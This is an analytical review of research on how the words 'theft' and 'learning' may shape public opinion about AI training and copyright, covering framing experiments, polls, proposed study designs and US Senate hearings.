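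*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, analyzes 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose about tenfold after the launch, and articles connected AI with danger more often. The researchers used software that labels the role each part of a sentence plays, such as who acts and who is at risk. Because it records who is doing what, the method could be used to study the difference between "the company copied the book" and "the model learned from the book". However, the researchers studied danger in general, and their articles stop about halfway through 2023.

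Copyright was a minor subject in the largest of these collections. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Xian and colleagues used software to identify the topics of 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. The main topics were business, companies' technical progress, regulation and security, and education. The tone was mostly neutral to positive, and most positive in the business articles. The collection ends a month before *The New York Times* sued, so it excludes nearly all of the litigation that brought "theft" into headlines.

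*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki et al., 2024) analysed about three million posts from January 2019 to March 2023 and grouped the users by occupation. Most groups were positive about generative AI, but illustrators were exceptionally negative, mainly because of how developers had used artworks to build the systems. This supports the chronology, in which illustrators were the first to speak of stolen art. However, the study scored how positive or negative the posts were, which doesn't show whether illustrators used the word "theft".

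### Did the slogan change the question?

Supporters and critics of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" both tend to assume that such slogans shift the public's question from how to help a promising industry grow to how to stop a crime. This is plausible, but no published study appears to have measured it.

A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether the slogan changed the question under debate in the press. She could collect news articles on AI and copyright from 2025 and 2026 and have two people independently record which question each article leaves open, such as whether licensing rules would slow American companies down or how much those companies should pay. She would also note whether "theft" is used by the reporter, a quoted campaigner or the headline writer. If the slogan changed the question, articles about how much companies should pay should increase faster after January 22, 2026 than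 before. Reporters should also begin to use "theft" in their own sentences, not only in quotations.

Even a clear jump would be hard to attribute to the campaign. The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement had put pirated books on front pages four months before the launch, and Carreyrou's suit was one month old. The music publishers' suit and the unsealed Microsoft documents followed within the year. Comparing local news in cities whose bus stations had the advertisements with local news in other cities could partly separate the campaign's effect from these events. But the signatories' posts reached every city at once, which would shrink any difference.

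The campaign's own material also doesn't fit the claim well. IPWatchdog quotes it warning that unlicensed training endangers American jobs, growth and "soft power", and even "America's AI superiority". Those are arguments about innovation. The organisers seem to have wanted to win the argument over the old question as well as raise a new one, and their slogan keeps "innovation", the companies' favourite word, while disputing their right to it. When the policy groups and the Copyright Alliance then argued about training in detail, they focused on a third question, who would be paid if the law required licences.

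## How much a word can change opinion: the general evidence

Psychologists and pollsters have spent decades measuring how wording affects people's answers on subjects other than AI. Some found that a change of phrase turned majority support into majority opposition, and others found no difference. Much of that variation comes from test design, so a study's design matters as much as its result when someone cites it as evidence about the word "theft".

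The cleanest design keeps the facts the same and changes only the description. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 had the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

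Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so anyone who prefers the certain option under one description should prefer it under the other. Some psychologists object that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different. The effect itself has been replicated. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, gave the problem to more than 6,000 people and found an effect roughly half the original size.

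The imaginary disease experiment is a poor model for the argument over AI training. Nobody had an opinion about the disease beforehand, and nobody was arguing for the other description. More importantly, the experiment's two descriptions stated the same quantity, while the two sides of the AI argument disagree about whether "stole" and "learned from" describe the same act.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

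The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, offers a closer comparison. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems, and it words some of the questions in two ways, giving each version to different people. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports a net score for each version, the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". These are the 2018 scores for five pairs.

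| More popular wording | Net score | Less popular wording | Net score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | +66.0 | Welfare | −15.3 | 81.3 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | +43.6 | Assistance to big cities | −12.1 | 55.7 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | +62.5 | Law enforcement | +43.3 | 19.2 |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | +49.7 | Assistance to Blacks | +35.5 | 14.2 |
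| Dealing with drug addiction | +63.6 | Drug rehabilitation | +55.1 | 8.5 |

A net score exaggerates the gap, because a person who would answer "too little" to one version and "too much" to the other counts twice. Even so, a gap of 81 points means that at least four people in ten would have answered the other version differently. AP-NORC (2020), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found the same split. Half of Americans thought the country spent too much on welfare, and six in ten thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor.

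"Assistance" is more popular than "welfare" but less popular than "solving the problems", so a word's effect on opinion depends on what it replaces. An experiment could easily find a large gap between "theft" and "learning" but almost none between "theft" and "unlicensed copying".

The gap may also not be purely an effect of wording. In the United States "welfare" refers to particular programmes, which, according to Smith and Son, many people consider a failure. A person could consistently want the government to do more for the poor and spend less on those programmes, so part of the gap comes from people answering a different question.

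A more recent poll, YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), randomly assigned 1,110 American adults in June 2024 to questions about government "welfare" or government "assistance". YouGov reported that the choice of word made no significant difference. With around 550 people in each half, the poll could have missed a gap of a few points, but not one nearly as large as the older gap.

The most likely explanation is that YouGov's questions gave people more information. They asked about aid to a named group, such as students or homeless people, so respondents didn't have to guess who was getting the money. "Assistance" without "to the poor" may also be a less sympathetic phrase. If the first explanation is right, "stole" should have less influence on someone who has just read how a company obtained and used a novel than on someone who knows only that the company used it in some way.

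### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments on metaphor come closer to testing a single loaded word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what the city should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police and building jails, and social reform, such as improving schools and reducing poverty. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read about a beast and 56% from those who read about a virus.

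A second experiment, with 253 adults recruited online, changed just one word in the opening sentence, and the results were 71% and 54%. In another, 178 people chose one of four subjects to investigate before advising the city. After "beast", 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% after "virus". Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people pointed to the statistics.

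Two variations produced no effect. In one, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, and the two groups gave practically identical answers. In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor has to come early so that it can shape how people interpret the rest of the text. By that reasoning, "theft" in a headline should matter more than "theft" in a quotation at the end of the article.

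They found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people picked the best policy from a list, but another laboratory later could not reproduce it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the original design had three gaps. It had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" pushed them away from it. Participants weren't asked for their opinions before they read the report. Later phrases, such as the one about the city's weakened "defense systems", might have kept the metaphor going, in which case the effect did not come from one word. So they added a version that simply called crime "a problem" and another without the supporting phrases, and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's preferences both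 before and after reading.

The four experiments had 253 participants in the Netherlands and then 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Participants ranked five policies and were scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read crime described as a "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem", so the choice of word had essentially no effect. Reading about crime did change opinion. In the first American experiment, it raised the average from 0.75 to 1.15, and the rise was much the same whichever version people read.

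In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as closer to reform than enforcement. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had given it an average of 59 in the earlier research, but a new sample in 2014 gave it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, readers of "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own. Under the old classification, readers of "beast" in the combined data had been slightly less likely to choose enforcement.

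The new classification was based on ratings of the policies by people who took no part in the experiments, which is a point in its favour. But researchers who reclassify answers after seeing the results have more freedom to find an effect than if they had fixed the rules in advance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky avoided this problem in a further experiment that offered 521 people only two policies, police patrols or school reform. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus".

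That 7.6-point gap is barely statistically significant and less than half the size of the original. In 2011 they had called the metaphor's effect larger than the difference between Republicans and Democrats. In the two-option experiment, however, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a difference about three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

The results on both sides are consistent with a real effect of about five points. An experiment with a few hundred people would usually miss an effect of that size and would sometimes exaggerate it. Steen and colleagues calculated that each of their three smaller experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect.

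### Pooling the experiments

In a meta-analysis, researchers pooled 91 experiments on metaphor in politics from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants in all, to get a steadier estimate than any single experiment can give. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a plain one, so the analysis excludes the 2011 beast and virus experiments.

Researchers usually measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Across all 91 experiments, *d* was 0.11. It averaged 0.04 in the 55 experiments that changed only a few metaphorical words, and 0.22 in the other 36, which recast a whole issue in metaphorical terms, for instance by covering an election as a contest of military-style strategy.

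Suppose half the people who read a plain account of the novelist's case think the company should pay her. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.04 would raise that share to about 51.6%, and a *d* of 0.22 would raise it to about 58.7%. The 15-point gap in the imaginary experiment, 70% for "stole" and 55% for "learned from", would need a *d* of about 0.40. A researcher would need roughly 20,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting the smallest of these effects, 1.6 points.

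Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as which policy people prefer. They had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. So "theft" might persuade quite a few readers that a company broke the law without changing many minds about what Congress should do. Effects were larger in journal experiments than in dissertations and conference papers, 0.13 against 0.05. That difference could be chance, but it may mean that the published average is too high.

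Political framing in general changes opinion more than metaphor does. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing plausibly has the larger effect because many of these experiments give people a reason as well as a word. For example, an article can present an extremist rally as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public safety, and each version gives readers a different argument.

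*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of text analyses and experiments, found that text analysts typically reported strong effects in line with the metaphor, while experimenters reported weaker ones. Text analysts usually infer a phrase's influence from the phrase itself, which is a good reason to trust the experiments more. But the review also found that the metaphors in the analysed texts were more negative and extreme than those in the experiments. Experiments that use mild metaphors may therefore underestimate the effect of harsh ones such as "theft".

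### Opposing words, time and prior opinion

Most framing experiments show each person one side of an issue. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people see both. They used two issues, a plan to limit a city's growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally, and varied which arguments people read, how strong the arguments were and how often they appeared. An argument's strength mattered more than repetition, and strong arguments on both sides tended to offset each other. Amsalem and Zoizner likewise found only small effects in experiments with competing frames.

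That is a problem for a campaign that relies on repetition, as "Stealing Isn't Innovation" did when hundreds of people posted the same graphics on the same day. But a word can matter a good deal to a campaign even if it faces a competing word and the public's average opinion doesn't change. If only the AI companies had a memorable word, their opponents would lose whatever "theft" now does to offset "learning".

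Effects also fade. In a 2003 experiment on campaign finance, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the effect of reading a one-sided article had disappeared ten days later. It also disappeared when people discussed the issue with others who had read the opposing article. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese later found that some effects of news articles lasted for two weeks, mainly among people who knew a moderate amount about politics. These studies are a better guide to the effect of seeing a word once than to the effect of seeing it in headlines for several years. With repeated exposure, the effects might add up, or each might fade before the next.

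People who already have an opinion can react to a frame in ways its author didn't intend. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run in Switzerland during a heated referendum on immigration. Arguments and party cues moved voters closer to the side they already supported, whichever side the argument favored. This is only one referendum, but it resembles the AI dispute more than an invented city does. If people react to "theft" the same way, an illustrator and a software engineer who read the same headline would end up further apart, and the average of their opinions might not change.

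If participants in an experiment have already met a word many times, meeting it once more may have very little effect. Druckman and Thomas Leeper call this pretreatment. If an experiment on "theft" in late 2026 found no effect, it could mean that the word never had any influence, or that it had already influenced everyone who was open to it, including those in the comparison group.

### Why a word changes an answer

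One explanation is that people judge a case partly by what its label brings to mind. "Welfare" may make them think of waste and undeserving recipients, and "theft" may make them think of burglars. The noncentral fallacy works this way, and the effect should be strongest in people who answer quickly and haven't thought much about the subject.

Another explanation is that people learn something from the word, or believe they do. A reader who knows nothing about AI training can reasonably infer from "the company stole her novel" that the company had no permission and probably broke the law. But the reader may also infer too much, for example that a court has ruled against the company. Metaphorical words affect beliefs more than attitudes, which fits this explanation quite well.

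People can also infer from a word which side the speaker is on. Someone who distrusts technology companies may hear "theft" as her own side's word and adopt it along with the opinion, while someone who admires those companies may hear it as the other side's slogan and stop listening. This would produce the Swiss pattern, in which people move towards the camp they already belong to.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying what participants know and who is speaking. If "stole" loses its effect once everyone has read an accurate account of how the company got the book and what the courts have said, people had been using the word as information. If the effect survives, it more likely comes from the word's associations. If the effect changes when the same sentence comes from a novelist, a Republican senator or a Microsoft scientist, people are probably responding to which side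 the speaker is on. Almost any real audience will include people who react in each of these ways.

### What to expect from "theft"

"Theft" could have a larger effect than "beast" or "virus" because it accuses somebody of a crime and many people who use it mean it literally. It is more like "welfare", which carries decades of associations and refers to something slightly different from its alternative. But other factors should make the effect smaller. People have been arguing publicly about AI training for four years, its defenders can reply that it is "learning", and many of those who care most have already chosen a side.

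How much a word changes opinion should depend heavily on how much else people are told. A pollster who asks some people whether AI companies should be allowed to "steal" books, and others whether models should be allowed to "learn" from them, could plausibly find a gap of tens of points. Neither answer would be good evidence of settled public opinion. If people instead read articles that differ only in those two words and explain the copying, the fair use argument and the author's complaint, a gap of a few points seems more likely, and it may disappear within weeks. An experiment with tweets about AI art has tested wording on a related question, but the general research gives no reason to expect an effect of the same size in a long article.

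The effect should also be larger on whether people think the company did something illegal than on whether they want a new licensing law. For people who already feel strongly, the word may mostly be a way to express what they think. Daniel Hopkins, a political scientist, studied the American health care debate of 2009 and 2010, when opponents of reform warned of "death panels". He concluded that politicians' rhetoric influenced how people explained their opinions more than it influenced the opinions themselves. If that is also true of the debate over AI training, a rise in the number of people who call training "theft" would be weak evidence that more people had turned against it.

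## Experiments and surveys on labels for AI

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a University of Delaware experiment on how far a single tweet could shift Americans' opinion of AI art. In December 2022, while artists were filling ArtStation's front page with an anti-AI image, the researchers surveyed 1,035 adults, using quotas to match the US population on gender, age, race, education, income and region. They randomly assigned each person to see one of four real tweets or none, then asked everyone the same questions.

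Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, tweeted that making AI art "is real art" and that he had spent an hour and a half adjusting his pictures. The artist R. J. Palmer posted four generated images, wrote that they looked completely human-made, and said he was "extremely concerned". CNN tweeted that some artists had found out their work "was used to train AI. Now they're furious." *The New York Times* tweeted about the AI picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, including artists' complaint that this was more or less cheating and the winner's reply that he had broken no rules.

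Brewer and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, each from 0 to 4. The first measures support for AI art, based on whether people favoured developing the generators, thought their images could be real art, and would let them compete against human art. The second measures the belief that generators will steal artists' styles and take their jobs. The table shows how far each group differed from the people who saw no tweet, after adjusting for age, politics, media habits and similar factors.

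| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that generators steal styles and take jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi: AI art is real art | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| Palmer: an artist is concerned | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| CNN: artists are furious | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| *The New York Times*: both sides | −0.08 | +0.01 |

Only the effects of Doshi's and Palmer's tweets on support are statistically significant. The effect of CNN's tweet on support falls just short (p = 0.07, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100). The standard deviation of answers was about one point on a five-point scale, and the two significant effects are each roughly a quarter of that. For Palmer's tweet, this is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving down one point. These effects are respectable for one tweet, and slightly larger than the average effect of describing a whole issue through a metaphor.

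The *Times* tweet had no significant effect, which is unsurprising when people see both sides at once. CNN's tweet was the only one of the four to mention training, and it moved opinion less than Palmer's general worry did. This is weak evidence against the idea that the training dispute sways the public, because with about 200 people in each group the difference could be chance.

The belief that generators steal styles and take jobs hardly changed, the reverse of the usual pattern, in which metaphors affect beliefs more than attitudes. The survey's design may explain this, because everyone read just before the questions that image generators use "data sets of existing images from the internet". People who had seen no tweet therefore learned much of what CNN's readers had.

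### The word in the question

None of the four tweets contained the word "theft" or "steal", but Brewer and colleagues asked everyone in the survey whether image generators "will steal the art styles of human artists". Of those who answered, 47% agreed and 21% disagreed. No one was given a version with "copy" or "learn from", so it is unknown how much of the 47% came from the verb. The question also applies "steal" to art styles, which copyright doesn't protect.

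Many people accepted the accusation without drawing the conclusion campaigners would like. Only 20% of the sample opposed the development of AI art generators, so at least 27% agreed that generators will steal styles and did not oppose developing them. Scores for support and for negative beliefs were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and people who followed technology news closely scored higher on both. Someone may think a new technology will involve some stealing and still find it exciting, or may have no view on what anyone should do about it.

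People who saw Palmer's tweet held more negative beliefs about generators than people who saw Doshi's, as common sense would suggest, but one sentence in the article reports this 0.32-point difference backwards. In the article's table, Palmer's readers are 0.18 points above the group that saw no tweet, and Doshi's readers are 0.14 below it.

Using real tweets made the experiment realistic but hard to interpret. Each tweet had its own pictures and author, and Brewer and colleagues say they can't tell which of these made the difference. They also measured opinion only once, right after people read the tweet. In late 2022, 45% of people neither supported nor opposed developing the generators. A tweet can more easily influence such people than people who have since heard about AI and art for four years.

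### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people choose their own words for AI, whereas Brewer and colleagues had offered them the word "steal". In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, by completing the phrase "AI is like". Software grouped the nearly 11,800 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged these groups into 20.

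The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). "Thief" came last, with 57 people (0.5%). Even that figure overcounts the people who object to how companies train AI, because the group includes answers such as "Job stealing" and "Taking people's jobs". One person called AI "a grave robber", clearly referring to its use of other people's work.

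Comparisons close to "learning" were much more common. In total, 629 people compared AI to a child, which one person said "absorbs and learns from those around it", or to an animal in training, eleven times as many as compared it to a thief. But the question was how AI works, so few of them can have been giving an opinion on copyright. A person who thinks that companies stole the training data could still answer "a search engine".

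The 0.5% and 47% figures are compatible because the first reflects how rarely "thief" comes to mind when people explain AI, and the second how readily they accept the word "steal" when a survey offers it. The topics also differed, since Brewer and colleagues asked only about image generators. The gap is encouraging for a campaign, because it suggests that many people who don't think of the word themselves will accept it from someone else.

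The few people who described AI as a "thief" scored 0.60 points lower on a five-point scale of trust in AI and 0.69 points lower on a seven-point scale of willingness to use it, after adjusting for age, gender, race and how much they used AI. No other metaphor had as strong a link with either measure. The distrust may have come before the word, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show causation. All 20 metaphors together explained only about 3% of the variation in trust beyond what people's backgrounds and use of AI explained.

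Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and usually fewer than 3% were 65 or older. The share of "thief" answers showed no clear trend over a period when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, but with about five such answers a month, only a very large change would have been visible.

When people use the words of the dispute, their choice of words tends to follow their opinions. *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (2024), a study of Japanese opinions about generative AI, divided people into supporters and critics. The critics spoke of "theft" and of "destroying creative culture", while the supporters thought that "learning copyrighted materials" should not face too many restrictions. But some supporters conceded that "unauthorized learning" showed a lack of respect for creators. Japanese uses the same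 word, *gakushū*, for a pupil's learning and a model's training, so a critic can condemn the learning itself. In English, "learning" may sound approving partly because "training" is available as a drier alternative.

### Human-like, hopeful and frightening descriptions

Cheng and colleagues also found that people's metaphors for AI became more human-like over the period. People more often compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer. If this continues, "the model learned from her novel" may come to sound more natural. Researchers have separately run a fairly careful test of whether such language changes people's opinions.

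Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans without a background in computer science seven or eight pages of articles about AI, in one of two versions with the same content. One version described AI in human terms, such as that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Some people read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis covered 718 people who had passed a reading test.

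Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of their 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like language makes no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive. The measures included views on whether AI is good for society, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

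The result on responsibility is the most relevant to the word "learning". The sentence "the model learned from her novel" leaves out the company, so a reader might blame the company less. Some of the edits by Hou and colleagues made a similar change. One version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other said that companies use algorithms to make predictions. Participants read short stories in which an AI system caused harm, then ranked the user, the developer and the system by responsibility. Human-like language did not noticeably shift blame away from the developer. But the stories were about harms such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and no question mentioned copyright or payment. People may judge differently when a developer's defense is that the model only did what a human reader does.

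A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on who is responsible for harms and on AI replacing workers changed little. Reading can therefore change opinions within a single session, and Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance matters more than its style.

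Other experiments on hopeful and frightening accounts of AI support this. Brewer and colleagues report that James Bingaman and others found in 2021 that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box of troubles that nobody can put back. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a larger test with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a comparison group read neither.

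On a scale from −100 to 100, the comparison group rated AI's effect on the environment at about 9. The hopeful text raised this rating by 21 points and the frightening one lowered it by 29. On a scale of the same length, the frightening text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, from an already fairly high 42. Facts about energy use thus changed what people believed much more than what they wanted the government to do, and the same may well be true of facts about copying.

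Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist, and it made almost no difference. That is a small reason to doubt that Brent Hecht's position at Microsoft gave his phrase about the "largest theft of labor" special force with the public. However, neither the scientist nor the journalist was speaking against an employer's interest, as Hecht was.

These texts gave people facts and arguments, while "theft" is only one word. It may still act more like the frightening articles than like the human-like descriptions, because it at least seems to imply that the company had no right to do what it did. "Learning" resembles the language that Hou and colleagues tested, which had little effect. If these comparisons hold, "theft" would change more people's opinions than "learning" does. This is a guess from experiments on other wording, and "learning", the companies'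 word, might affect opinion in a way those experiments didn't measure, for example by making a demand for payment seem odd.

People may also add a new worry to the ones they already have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about AI as a threat to human survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Similarly, "Stealing Isn't Innovation" may leave most people with two public questions, rather than replacing one with the other as some say it does.

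### Polls on permission and payment

Pollsters ask people what rules they want for training data, and the answers depend a good deal on who is asked. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 people who research or build AI. They recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and most respondents lived in Europe, so the figures don't represent any country's population. *FicSim* (2025), a paper about a collection of fan fiction, cites a 2023 Authors Guild survey of writers. *Dream machine* (2026) describes the British government's consultation, where people who chose to respond picked from four options. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports the answers of about 250 artists.

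| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (Loakman and Lin) | Training on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent | 90% against, 4% in favour |
| AI researchers and developers (Loakman and Lin) | The same | 64% against, 31% in favour |
| Writers, 2023 (*FicSim*) | Use of their own work for training without their explicit consent | 96% against |
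| British consultation (*Dream machine*) | Which of four legal options to adopt | 88% for licences in all cases |
| Artists (*When Algorithms Meet Artists*) | Whether developers must disclose in detail what art they train on | 81% in favour |
| The same artists | What compensation would be fair | About 35% chose some form of payment |

The highest figures come from questions that say consent is missing. Few people will approve of anything a company does to someone "without their explicit consent", so the phrase probably adds to the opposition even though it is accurate. A question about whether companies may train on "publicly available" text would describe much of the same material but probably draw milder answers. The table can't show how much milder, because each question went to different people.

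YouGov (2024) asked 12,876 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". The question combines "open", which makes the material sound free to use, with "copyrighted", which makes it sound owned, and mentions neither consent nor payment. YouGov also asked how often people think the companies have permission and, whatever their own opinion, who they expect to win in court. Asking these questions separately is useful because some people may oppose training on the belief that the law forbids it, while others may oppose it but expect the companies to win.

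In Loakman and Lin's survey, about three in ten people who work on AI would allow training without consent, compared with one in 25 members of the public. Both groups read the same question, so wording can't explain the gap. Loakman and Lin suggest that AI workers know how slow and expensive it is to trace every rights holder, and that they may earn more if training is easy. Both explanations could be true. Even so, AI workers who oppose training without consent outnumber those who support it by two to one.

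The artists' most surprising answers were about money. Although the options for payment included a flat fee, several ways of sharing revenue and a tax on AI, 20% would donate their work freely, and 22% wanted no money as long as nobody used the model for profit. While 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 46% saw them as a positive development in art, so some must have held both opinions. The campaigns ask, in short, for artists to be paid, but that is a poor summary of what these artists said when they had several other options.

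People may also feel that artists have a claim on AI images even when no one mentions theft. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) describes an AI art competition with 432 ordinary people, some of whom made pictures with a generator while others judged them. Asked who should count as the author of an image, participants most often named the person who used the generator and the artists whose work had trained it, and less often the company or the model. They answered similarly about who should have the right to copy and display the image. These answers support giving artists a share without accusing the company of a crime.

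### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same account of AI training and varies only whether the company "stole" the work or the model "learned" from it. All the evidence on how those two words affect opinion is therefore indirect.

Several recent experiments are relevant but vary something other than words such as "theft" or "learning". *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) had 1,705 people judge a poet who enters someone else's poem in a contest. In the first three of five experiments, people thought it worse to take the poem from a little-known blog than from a friend or from ChatGPT. The source of the poem changed, but not the word for taking it. *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* (Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, 2025) told some students that an artist had altered a picture made by AI and others that he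 had altered one he drew himself. The students could see both the original and the altered picture, and they judged the artist's contribution almost entirely by how much he had changed, regardless of the label. Labels seem to matter less when people can check the facts for themselves, which hardly anyone can do with AI training.

A cheap test would repeat the question that Brewer and colleagues asked, but vary the verb. A third of the sample would say whether generators will "steal" artists' styles, a third whether they will "copy" them, and a third whether they will "learn" them. With about 1,000 people, the test could reliably detect a gap of 11 percentage points or more between versions. It would show how much the choice of verb affects the poll result, but not whether the verb changes people's opinions about what the law should be.

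For that, people would need to read a short account of a case, such as that of the novelist, and then answer questions that contain none of the disputed words. The account would need at least four versions:

1. The company stole her novel to train its model.
2. The company copied her novel to train its model.
3. The company taught its model with her novel.
4. The company's model learned from her novel.

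The version with "copied" is a neutral baseline. The version with "taught" keeps the company as the subject while still likening training to human learning. Comparing "the company stole" with "the model learned" would change both the subject and the verb, so either could explain a difference in the answers.

Every version would also have to say how the company got the book. Otherwise readers will guess, and those who read "stole" will guess differently from those who read "learned". Half the participants could read that the company bought a copy and half that it downloaded one from a pirate site. "Stole" may add little to the pirate-site version, because many readers will already have thought of the word. In the bought-copy version it might be more persuasive, or it might seem unfair and make readers sympathise with the company.

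After the story, the researchers should ask about beliefs and preferences separately, as YouGov did. They should ask whether the company broke the law, whether it should have asked permission, whether it should have to pay the novelist, and whether Congress should require licences for everyone. They could also give each participant a dollar to keep or donate to a writers' charity, to test behaviour as well as opinion. Two weeks later, they should ask the same people the same questions without repeating the story.

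If about half the public would otherwise say that the company should pay, such an experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a shift of five points. Four versions of the story and two ways of getting the book make eight groups, or roughly 12,500 people, slightly fewer than YouGov polled in two days in May 2024. Groups of about 200, like those of Brewer and colleagues, could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. Testing whether the word has a different effect when the company bought the book would take about 25,000 people.

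Another group should read both the novelist saying "stole" and the company answering "learned", since most people now encounter the words that way. Many participants will have heard both words long before the experiment, so the researchers should ask which ones they remember, but only at the end, so that the question doesn't introduce the words to participants beforehand.

An experiment that compares "stole" with "learned from" also needs a neutral version, such as "copied", to show which word changed people's opinions. Suppose that 60% of those who read "stole" want the company to pay, compared with 50% of those who read "learned from". If "copied" also produces 60%, "stole" had no effect, and the companies' term, "learned from", persuaded some people to excuse the copying. If "copied" produces 50%, "stole" accounts for the whole difference.

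## From testimony to bill in the United States

Nobody can randomly assign senators to hear that AI companies "stole" books or that their models "learned" from them. But Congress publishes hearing transcripts and bill texts, so anyone can check whether senators who used a word in a hearing also wrote it into their bills. Senators used their harshest language about AI training in July 2025. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

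### Five witnesses in 2023

The Senate's intellectual property subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright on July 12, 2023. Its chairman, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, opened by playing a parody of "New York, New York", with words by ChatGPT and an AI imitation of Frank Sinatra's voice. He had the rights holders' permission. Five witnesses then testified. The table summarises their positions, based on the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

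| Witness | Role | How the witness described training | What the witness wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Brooks | Head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes image generators | Models "study" data, like a person who visits a gallery to learn to draw | Fair use, with voluntary opt-outs |
| Dana Rao | General counsel of the software company Adobe | "Like the human brain, AI learns" from what people give it | A "Do Not Train" tag and a federal right against impersonation |
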